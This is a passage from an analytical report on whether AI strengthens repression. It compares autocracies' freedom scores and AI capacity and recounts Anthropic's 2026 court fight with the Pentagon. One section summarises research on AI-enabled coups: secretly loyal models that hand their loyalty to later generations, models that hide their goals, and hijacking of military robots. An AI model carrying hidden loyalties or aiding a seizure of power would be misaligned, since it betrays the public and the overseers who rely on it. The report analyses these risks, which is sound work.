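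Amodei supports his ranking with a parenthetical remark that most undemocratic countries are less repressive than China and that harsher ones, such as North Korea, have no significant AI industry. If he is right on both points, China's is the only government with both a strong will to repress and a domestic AI industry it can use to do so.

### What the indices measure

No major index measures only repression. *Freedom in the World*, published every year by the American advocacy group Freedom House, gives each country 0 to 4 points on 25 questions, for up to 40 points on political rights, such as fair elections, and 60 on civil liberties, such as free speech. Freedom House's *Countries and Territories* notes that armed groups and other non-state actors can also take away freedom, so a country in a civil war can score as low as a police state.

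*Freedom on the Net*, from the same organisation, covers only the internet. Its 21 questions are about whether people can get online, what they can read and publish there, and whether the authorities spy on them or punish them for their online activity.

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) ranks 179 countries on a Liberal Democracy Index that runs from 0 to 1. V-Dem, the Swedish institute that compiles the index, typically has five or more experts rate a country on each question. The index combines free elections with civil liberties, the rule of law, and courts and parliaments that can restrain the government, so a monarchy without national elections will score close to zero even if it locks up few of its critics.

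The Carnegie Endowment's scores come from political scientist Steven Feldstein's *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* (2026), which combines the answers to eight expert survey questions into a single number. The questions cover website filtering, internet shutdowns, the blocking, censoring and monitoring of social media, false information from the government and from political parties, and arrests for political posts. The Digital Society Project's *DSP Codebook v8* (2026) describes the survey as covering the internet and social media. None of the eight questions is about AI or street cameras, so a city could install face recognition throughout its streets without changing its country's score.

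The table compares three of these measures with what each country has in the way of AI:

| Country | Freedom in the World 2026 (0–100) | Civil liberties part (0–60) | Freedom on the Net 2025 (0–100) | Liberal Democracy Index 2025 (0–1) | Domestic language models | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 9 | 11 | 9 | 0.04 | Near the frontier | Large, but short of the best chips |
| Saudi Arabia | 9 | 8 | 25 | 0.05 | ALLaM, far from the frontier | First 100 MW of a large campus under construction |
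| UAE | 18 | 13 | 28 | 0.08 | Falcon, far from the frontier | First 200 MW built, 5 GW planned |
| Qatar | 25 | 18 | Not covered | 0.09 | Fanar, far from the frontier | $20 billion joint venture announced in 2025 |
| Russia | 12 | 8 | 17 | 0.06 | YandexGPT and GigaChat, far from the frontier | Scarce, with chips imported through intermediaries |
| Iran | 10 | 6 | 13 | 0.10 | None near the frontier | Little, under sanctions |
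| North Korea | 3 | 3 | Not covered | 0.01 | None known | Older and grey-market chips |

### Is China unusually repressive?

On the whole, the indices support Amodei. Freedom House rates 59 countries as Not Free, including China. Of the other 58, 43 score higher than China, 2 score the same and 13 score lower. V-Dem classifies 92 countries as autocracies, and only eight of them score lower than China. As far as these indices can measure repression, most undemocratic countries are less repressive than China.

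Freedom House gives 13 countries lower scores than China, including Turkmenistan, Eritrea, Myanmar and Tajikistan. Some of the others, such as South Sudan and Somalia, are poor and at war, and their governments may be too weak to run a surveillance state.

Belarus, which scores 7, comes closest to being a counterexample. The Insider reports that the Belarusian company Synesis developed Kipod, an AI platform that connects more than 13,000 cameras to the security service's biometric databases. Although Belarus has no frontier laboratory, the authorities used AI to search footage of the 2020 and 2021 protests for faces, including blurred or partly covered ones, and imprisoned people years after they had marched.

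Amodei's ranking, however, is about undemocratic countries with large data centres, and there are few of those. Of the three Gulf states in the table, the Emirates score twice as high as China in *Freedom in the World* and Qatar almost three times as high, but Saudi Arabia has the same score as China. "Most" is still correct, since two of the three score higher than China.

### Where the answer depends on the index

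Four of the other six countries in the table, including Saudi Arabia, Russia and Iran, look more repressive than China on civil liberties, the part of the Freedom House score closest to repression. Only the Emirates and Qatar look less repressive. Saudi Arabia gets 8 points out of 60 for civil liberties, and China gets 11. China's total is only 9 because it gets minus 2 for political rights, where Freedom House can deduct points from a government that deliberately changes the ethnic make-up of a region.

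*Freedom on the Net 2025* gave China 9 points for internet freedom, tied with Myanmar for the lowest score and far below Saudi Arabia's 25 and the Emirates' 28. The two Gulf states got most of their points for access and content. For user rights, which include protection from surveillance and arrest, each got only 5 points out of 40, and China got none.

Gulf governments let people see and say more online than China does, but can punish them severely for it. Such a government may gain more from a language model than one that has already blocked most online discussion, because it has more messages to read and its critics are less used to hiding what they think.

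On the Liberal Democracy Index, only North Korea scores below China in the table, but the differences are tiny. Saudi Arabia scores 0.01 above China, a gap slightly smaller than the margin of uncertainty Nord and colleagues give for each score. Iran scores highest of the seven, at 0.10, just ahead of Qatar. Iran holds elections, though the authorities decide who may stand, whereas Qatar gets almost no points for electoral democracy. The index is therefore a poor guide to how much a person in either country has to fear from the police.

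*Freedom in the World 2026* covers calendar year 2025, and V-Dem's scores describe the situation on 31 December 2025, so neither includes the killings in Iran in January 2026. *Freedom on the Net 2026* (Vesteinsson, 2026) covers the year to May 2026 and places Iran among the world's worst environments for internet freedom, alongside China and Myanmar.

### North Korea manages without AI

North Korea fits Amodei's description. V-Dem ranks it second from last, ahead of Eritrea, and it has no known AI company of any importance. The Insider reports that its engineers use older or grey-market Nvidia and Qualcomm chips to run slimmed-down versions of demanding programs. The Insider has made mistakes about hardware, such as stating that DeepSeek trained its V4 model only on Huawei chips, but sanctions make it very likely that North Korea is short of advanced chips.

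This shortage has not made the government less repressive. It built its system of control decades before modern AI, using people. Households belong to neighbourhood units whose leaders watch them, North Koreans need permission to travel within the country, and hardly anyone may use the global internet. North Koreans have almost no freedom even though their government relies on human subordinates, which Amodei sees as a limit on repression.

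AI could still make North Korea's system more reliable, for instance by catching border guards who take bribes from refugees. The indices would barely change, because a country with 3 points out of 100 cannot fall much further. North Korea would also have to collect much more data first, because a model that reads messages is of little use where people send few of them. The government might have to give its citizens more technology before it could monitor them through it.

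### Theft and false identities

North Korea has found more use for AI abroad than at home. According to The Insider, North Korean hackers stole $2.1 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, about 60% of the sector's losses worldwide. Language models help them write malicious code and grammatically correct phishing emails, and look for weaknesses in cryptocurrency exchanges.

AI's role in this total is easy to overstate. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft of about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, so one break-in accounts for roughly 70% of the year's total. North Korean hackers were also very good at this before language models could help them. In March 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, they stole about $620 million from the Ronin network, according to the FBI.

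AI probably makes a bigger difference to North Korea's other source of foreign currency, IT workers who get remote jobs under false names and hand their wages to the state. They use AI to write CVs, generate photographs, and change their faces and voices during video interviews. Employers have started asking applicants to turn sideways on camera, which often breaks the disguise. The Insider reports that these workers have got into dozens of leading European companies.

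Better evidence comes from the United States. In July 2025 a court sentenced an Arizona woman who had helped North Korean workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies. According to the Justice Department, the scheme brought in more than $17 million. The following month, Anthropic reported that North Koreans had used Claude to get and keep jobs at large American technology companies, and that some of them could not write basic code or professional English without it.

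A state without an AI industry can therefore do serious damage abroad using other countries' models. But stealing from cryptocurrency exchanges does not require the best AI, and it is a long way from what Amodei fears most, which is one country dominating all the others.

The thefts also show that North Korea has enough money to train its own models. In principle, $2.1 billion would pay for at least ten clusters of the size DePue estimated for the largest Chinese training run. North Korea would also need suppliers willing to break the law to sell it a few thousand chips, and engineers who know how to train a large model. It has trained excellent hackers, and Amodei's premise depends on it not training excellent AI engineers too.

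### Russia has models but struggles to use them

Russia scores slightly better than China on both Freedom House indices and on V-Dem's. Its language models, YandexGPT and GigaChat, are tightly censored. It imports chips through intermediaries at extra cost. Russia is an access state by the definition used here, though it has more technical skill than most.

Russia's government wants a single national system that would use AI to analyse images from cameras across the country. In May 2026, according to The Insider, only about 7% of Russia's 15 million cameras were connected to AI. That is still about a million cameras, and their location matters more than their number. Russian police have used face recognition to stop people on their way to protests, and cameras in the metro are far more useful for this than cameras in village car parks.

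The project's budget is 2 billion roubles (about $24 million), or $1.60 per camera. That may pay for software to link the cameras but would not buy many chips to analyse their footage.

The Federal Security Service (FSB) had less success with text. Its Second Service, which deals with political opposition, commissioned an AI system called Pauk ("spider") from Mikord, a company in Kazan. One part of Pauk would collect Russian and foreign news on an internet-connected network. Another part would combine the news with FSB files on a closed network, pick out activists and opposition figures, and predict protests. Mikord couldn't build a system that ran stably across both networks, and the FSB suspended the project. Its officers still monitor the media with their old collection tools and write the daily summaries themselves.

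The Insider attributes Mikord's contracts to its ties with former senior officials. If so, Pauk failed because of how the state chose its supplier, and a better model might not have helped. A downloaded open-weight model can summarise news articles and pick out names, and the FSB could surely find the few dozen servers it would need. Connecting the model to secret files without exposing them is ordinary but difficult engineering, and a government still has to find people who can do it, so at least in 2026, downloading a model was not enough to produce a working surveillance system.

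Russia also lacks the computing power for some jobs. Technical experts told The Insider that the filtering equipment used by the internet regulator, Roskomnadzor, cannot run complex AI models on the country's live internet traffic. The regulator can still analyse stored traffic and block suspicious sites later, which is slower but may be good enough.

In the meantime the Kremlin relies on cruder methods. Moscow had a 19-day mobile internet shutdown in March 2026, according to Vesteinsson. The government has listed approved services, such as state media and the messenger Max, that should keep working during shutdowns, but in May 2026 people reported that some of these failed too. A law passed in February lets the FSB shut down the internet whenever the president decrees it.

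Russia may shut down the internet for reasons other than being unable to sort through what people write on it. In Ulyanovsk, officials said that restrictions would last until the end of the war in Ukraine. China, which has the best AI of any autocracy, still blocks much of the foreign internet. More AI would give the Kremlin more options, but it might go on using crude ones such as shutdowns.

### Iran used cameras, then live ammunition

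Iran has bought much of its surveillance technology abroad, including Russian face recognition. Its clearest use of AI has been to enforce the dress code for women. Cameras in streets and shopping centres detect women with uncovered hair, and software identifies them using the national database of biometric passports. According to The Insider, the system then issues fines and court summonses and blocks bank accounts without involving the police.

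Automated punishment removes the need for someone to act on what surveillance finds. If an officer is unwilling to arrest a woman in front of an angry crowd, a computer can still freeze her account that evening. Iran's dress code is a good test of whether automated punishment can force a population to obey, because the offence is visible and the offender's photograph is already on file.

It did not work well enough, as many women kept defying the rule. The uprising of January 2026 was much larger. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, millions of people protested across all 31 provinces, and the government brought in foreign militias to help defeat them. Vesteinsson reports that the authorities killed thousands of people, as many as 30,000 by some estimates, and imprisoned around 50,000, including some who had only posted on social media.

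The authorities also cut off almost the entire internet for 20 days. After the United States and Israel attacked in February, they cut it off again for about 88 days, the longest national shutdown that *Freedom on the Net* has recorded in 16 years. In the two worst crises of the year, the government chose shutdowns, which make it hard for people to organise, even though they also deprived it of the posts and messages that its surveillance software would analyse.

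By May 2026, Iranian companies were selling a service called "Internet Pro" that partly avoids this trade-off. Customers who pay five times the normal price and agree to surveillance can reach the global internet. The government can then watch these customers and keep everyone else disconnected. Monitoring this small group takes much less computing power than monitoring the whole population.

Like North Korea, Iran fits Amodei's description of a very repressive state without a significant AI industry. But few governments in recent years have killed so many of their own citizens in one month. Lacking an AI industry may make Iran less of a threat to other countries, but it did not protect Iranian protesters. With more capable AI, the authorities might have killed fewer people by arresting the organisers early, though Iranians would then have had no chance to protest.

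### Does cheaper AI spread repression?

Amodei's premises describe the situation in January 2026, and they could stop being true as AI gets cheaper. In *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, a Carnegie essay written with Feldstein, Joshi (2026) argues that AI repression is spreading. In 2021, a few repressive states accounted for most of it, with China in the lead. Since then, the cost of running advanced models has fallen so far that governments with less money and expertise can use them too. Joshi calls this the "democratization" of repression.

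The mechanism is plausible because a cluster that could screen the messages of 10 million people would cost about $15 million at the price used earlier, which almost any government can afford. Carrozza and colleagues make a similar argument about surveillance packages that countries can buy ready-made. Turkey has no frontier laboratory either. After the arrest of Istanbul's mayor set off protests, its security services compared street camera footage with social media profiles and detained about 2,000 protesters and journalists, according to The Insider.

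Joshi supports the argument with figures from Feldstein's index. The number of countries above the mean level of digital repression rose from 86 in 2021 to 91 in 2025, while the mean rose from 0.12 to 0.16.

The number of countries above the mean is weak evidence that repression has spread. If every government became more repressive by the same amount, the mean would rise and the number above it would stay the same. In many sets of scores, about half are above the mean. If the index covers the same 179 countries as V-Dem's, the share above the mean rose from 48% to 51%. But the 91 countries were compared with a higher mean than the 86 were, so more than 91 may have been above the old mean of 0.12.

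The rise in the mean is more informative, because it suggests that the typical country did become more repressive online, but it does not show by how much. The units come from a statistical method that finds a common pattern in the eight answers, so an increase from 0.12 to 0.16 does not mean a third more repression. Feldstein has also changed how he builds the index, so scores from the 2022 and 2026 versions are not directly comparable. Feldstein (2022), in *Digital Repression Index (updated 2021 data)*, took account of how many people use social media when calculating five of the variables, but his description of the 2026 version does not mention this step.

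Even a perfectly measured increase would not show that AI caused it. A government can order a shutdown by phone, and police can arrest someone for a post that a neighbour reported. The index records shutdowns like Iran's in 2026, which required no AI. A language model would help most with monitoring social media, which is only one of the index's eight items.

Changes of government also have a large effect. Bangladesh had the biggest improvement in *Freedom on the Net* two years running after a mass uprising removed its prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, in August 2024. AI got cheaper there during those years, as it did everywhere else, but the new government stopped shutting down the internet. The Carnegie figures fit Joshi's argument, but they would look much the same if governments had become harsher for political reasons and used whatever tools they had.

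### What could seven countries prove?

The seven countries in the table show no clear relationship between AI and repression. North Korea has the least AI and the lowest scores, but China has the most AI and is close to the bottom on every index. The Emirates probably come second for AI and are among the least repressive of the seven. Adding the world's other autocracies would not help much, because nearly all of them, from harsh Turkmenistan to comparatively mild Kuwait, lack an AI industry.

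The cases show that severe repression does not require AI, but nobody can observe how much worse North Korea or Iran would be with more AI.

One reason the harshest states have so little AI is that the United States and its allies refuse to sell advanced chips to North Korea, Iran and Russia, partly because of how those governments behave. Amodei's second premise is therefore true partly because of these export controls, and it could stop being true if they failed. Saudi Arabia scores as low as China, but its government is friendly to Washington, which lets American companies sell it chips under licence.

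Saudi Arabia is the country most likely to prove Amodei wrong. If Humain or another Saudi company trained a model close to the frontier, a state at least as repressive as China by some measures would have its own AI industry. A sharp fall in the Emirates' scores as their data centres come into use would also count against him, because the premise that such states are milder than China would have held only until they had the means to be harsher.

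Suppose that police in Turkmenistan, which scores 1 out of 100, used a downloaded model to find and imprison critics whom their informers had missed. Amodei's parenthesis would still be true, because Turkmenistan would still have no AI industry, but it would no longer be a reason to worry less about the country's citizens. By late 2026 nobody had documented such a case in any of the 13 countries that score below China. The closest case is the Malian surveillance platform that a consultant built with Claude, but Mali scores 21.

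## Do democracies that develop frontier AI pose the same risk?

A democracy that develops frontier AI could do more harm with it than any state that only has access to it, but courts, legislators and voters can still restrain its government. The United States is the main case. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for two purposes, and the government tried to bar the company from federal work. One court found this illegal, but another upheld a similar measure under a different law.

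### Why Amodei ranks democracies second

Amodei ranks the risk from democracies with frontier AI below that from China but above that from undemocratic countries with large data centres. Such a democracy's government doesn't have to acquire advanced AI, because companies under its jurisdiction already build it. It may also need very few people to use it against the public. Amodei fears that a handful of people could one day run a drone army by themselves, with too few "fingers on the button". Laws against such abuse can also weaken, and he writes that some safeguards are already eroding in some democracies, though he doesn't name any.

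Gaps in existing law could also allow surveillance to grow a great deal. Amodei thinks the US government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating the constitution. Nobody could have listened to all those recordings before, but AI could transcribe them and work out most citizens' loyalties. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he adds that American agencies can buy personal data from private companies and analyse it in bulk.

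He still wants democracies to have the best AI, including for their armies, because he sees no other way to resist autocracies. But he would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and suggests giving judges or a legal review panel an "off switch" for them.

In a democracy, judges can block a government's order to misuse AI, journalists can expose it, voters can remove the person who gave it, and companies can refuse to help. Most rulers of undemocratic states that only have access to frontier models face much weaker opposition. Amodei argues that AI could still let someone in a democracy seize power quickly or in secret, before these checks take effect. His argument assumes AI that can replace soldiers and officials. Until such AI exists, a president still needs many people to cooperate, which gives judges and voters more time to act.

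### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

Davidson and colleagues, writing for the research organisation Forethought, describe how a small group could seize power with AI, even in an established democracy.

One way a leader could use AI to seize power is to replace the people whose cooperation a coup needs. In one scenario, an army facing a foreign rival hurriedly buys robot soldiers and trains them to obey both the law and the president, without specifying which comes first. The robots then carry out some of the president's illegal orders. In government offices, AI loyal to a leader could also help watch and target opponents, without relying on officials who might object.

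The head of a laboratory could also replace his engineers with obedient AI and tell it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Each generation would then pass the loyalty on to the next, and eventually the army would buy a model that had it. Researchers have already built experimental models that hide their goals until they can act on them.

The last route is exclusive access. A few executives or officials could keep the most capable models for themselves and use them to design weapons, break into the army's robots or find loopholes in the constitution. They might not have to defeat the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the others from intervening.

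Davidson and colleagues do not compare developer states with access states, but their descriptions suggest this division:

| Route | Does it require domestic frontier development? | Could it happen in an access state? |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing people | No | Yes, if the ruler can buy the robots and fine-tune a downloaded model to obey him |
| Hidden loyalties | No, but somebody has to train or alter the model | Yes, though the plotter might be a foreign developer or a local engineer, and the ruler the victim |
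| Exclusive access | Yes, unless someone steals or shares an unreleased model | Only in a weaker form, if the ruler owns the only large cluster in the country |

Exclusive access is the strongest argument for Amodei's ranking. Davidson and colleagues argue that the leaders of a coup in the country with the most advanced AI might effectively take control of the rest of the world. A dictator who replaced his police with downloaded models would be harder to overthrow, but he wouldn't gain that kind of power abroad.

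Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview was less dangerous than exclusive access would have been, because many companies and government agencies had the model and no single group could use it against all the others. The United States also has several competing laboratories, which makes exclusive access harder to achieve than a single national project would.

The study relies on scenarios, and all three routes require AI far more capable than any that existed when the study came out in April 2025. Davidson and colleagues think precautions could make the risk very low. For example, developers could put rules against helping with coups into their contracts with governments. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how a government may react to limits in a contract.

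### What Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

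In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

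Amodei published his ranking in January 2026, in the middle of these talks. He was asking the American military to accept limits like those his essay recommends, so he had a stake in warning about democracies as well as China. But insisting on those limits also put an agreement worth up to $200 million at risk.

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it did not, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply its models without the restrictions. A supply-chain risk is the danger that an adversary will sabotage or spy on military systems through a supplier. The department's 2012 instructions describe such adversaries as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

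Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

### The government's argument

Americans elect a president, not Amodei, to command their armed forces. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. Amodei cannot easily dismiss this objection, because he lists AI companies among those that might misuse AI to gain power.

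The government also argued that it could not rely on Anthropic. Michael wrote that the company might disable Claude or change how the model behaves during a war. Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He argues that an army faces too much uncertainty if the supplier of an essential system keeps control over lawful uses.

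According to the court record, Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude, and it cannot alter or switch off a model after delivery. This undermines the fear that Anthropic could sabotage the military's models during a war. The government later argued that Anthropic might secretly change a model before delivering it. That is possible in principle and resembles the hidden loyalties that Davidson and colleagues describe, but any developer could do the same, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI models.

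A promise to keep to lawful uses would also protect the public less than it seems to. If Amodei is right about the gaps in American law, the government could legally carry out a lot of mass surveillance. A president with a loyal legislature could legalize more.

### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures at issue in her court on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

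Lin also doubted that officials believed Anthropic was dangerous. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement, and the government later discussed working with the company on Mythos. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means, MeriTalk reports.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought it reasonable to designate a company that refused to allow the two uses, and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas called it a "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail.

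Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, had suggested at a hearing in May that AI's unpredictability might justify the decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented from the September ruling.

Neither ruling overrides the other. The Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of military contracts under the law that the appeals court considered, but Lin blocked the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' dealings with the company. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court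 to grant it, because the court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Can a company refuse its own government?

Anthropic refused, sued and partly won, and it is hard to imagine DeepSeek doing the same to the Chinese army. Retired military officers, 149 former judges and employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court. By July, Congress was considering a defence bill that would bar the government from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

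But the refusal was expensive. Federal agencies started to drop Claude the day Trump gave the order, and Lin did not suspend the order until almost four weeks later. Anthropic feared that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. A smaller company might have given in. The government can also pressure developers in other ways, as it did in June when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users.

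The refusal also did not stop the military from seeking the same uses elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. In a memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater". Competition between laboratories makes it harder for a small group to monopolise the best AI, but it also helps a government find a supplier that will agree to its terms.

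Even the limits that Anthropic defended gave only modest protection. They existed only in the contract, and the company had no direct way to check whether the military followed them. The limit on surveillance covered only Americans, so it would have done nothing for people in other countries whose messages the US government reads, and who cannot vote that government out.

### Six systems in six countries

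The dispute was about what a democracy might do with frontier AI. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, examined what six governments and their suppliers had already done with simpler systems. They chose systems that credibly used AI for surveillance, predictive policing or information control, came from a range of political regimes, and had enough public documentation in English. They then traced each one through ten stages, from the original idea to its current use, and looked for features that enabled authoritarian practices:

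| System | Country | Purpose | Some of the features they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock cameras | United States | Reading licence plates in over 6,000 cities | Police give vague reasons for searches, and informal data sharing gets around state laws |
| Face recognition vans | United Kingdom | Identifying suspects | Officers have wide discretion and rules vary |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam | It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
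| Lavender | Israel | Recommending military targets in Gaza | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking each target |
| IJOP | China | Policing Xinjiang | It combines medical, location and other records, and targets Uyghurs |
| Sfera | Russia | Face recognition payments in the Moscow metro | Police used it to detain protesters, and security agencies are exempt from the law on biometric data |

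Sania and colleagues conclude that a country's regime type is not enough to predict whether its AI will enable authoritarian practices. They don't show that the danger is equal everywhere. They looked only for harmful features and left for later research those that might prevent harm, so their method could not have found that democracies have better protections.

One of the six cases suggests that some democracies do abandon flawed systems. Amsterdam dismantled SlimmeCheck after audits found bias, and officials cited test results showing that it did worse than the existing method. None of the other five systems is confirmed to have been shut down, though the Israeli army has reportedly stopped using Lavender. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, also sees a difference between regimes. The Chinese and Russian systems helped the authorities control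 information and act against people preemptively, while ineffective safeguards were more of a concern in the American and Israeli ones.

Public documents contain little about how the Chinese, Russian and Israeli systems are supervised, so the study may miss abuses or safeguards there. Democracies are not always more open, however. Investigators have revealed more about the technology behind China's IJOP than the public knows about Flock's in the United States. The study also covers only one system per country, which is too few to judge how common such abuses are.

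Developing frontier AI makes little difference to this kind of surveillance. None of the six systems depended on a frontier model. IJOP collects data with advanced cameras but reportedly uses simple rules to decide whom to detain. Sania and colleagues found enabling features in all six countries, though only the United States and China have frontier laboratories.

### What if a developer state stops being a democracy?

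Freedom House and V-Dem score how free a country is now, not what its government could do if the courts stopped restraining it. A country can lose its democracy much faster than it can build a frontier AI industry, which takes years. An autocrat who took over a country that already had one would inherit its laboratories, data centres and models.

Suppose a democracy with frontier AI has a 5% chance of being authoritarian in ten years, and an undemocratic access state is certain to stay as it is. If an authoritarian developer state could do more than 20 times as much harm as the access state, the democracy would pose the greater risk on average, even though it would probably remain democratic. Nobody has reliable estimates of either the probability or the ratio of harms. A factor of 20 seems plausible for power over other countries, but not for repression at home, because a state can do much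 of that with a downloaded model.

An autocrat might lose part of the industry, because engineers could leave, as many left Russia in 2022, or refuse to work for him. But they couldn't take the data centres with them, and the more research AI does by itself, the less he would need them.

China's regime could change as well. If China became a democracy and kept its AI laboratories, its current scores would overstate the long-term danger. Decisions about next year, such as whether to license a shipment of chips, can reasonably rely on how governments behave today, but rules about who may command autonomous weapons also have to work under future leaders.

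Davidson and colleagues recommend that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armies buy their systems from several suppliers. They want such rules in place before AI can help with a coup, though they accept that a powerful leader could remove many of the rules while seizing power.
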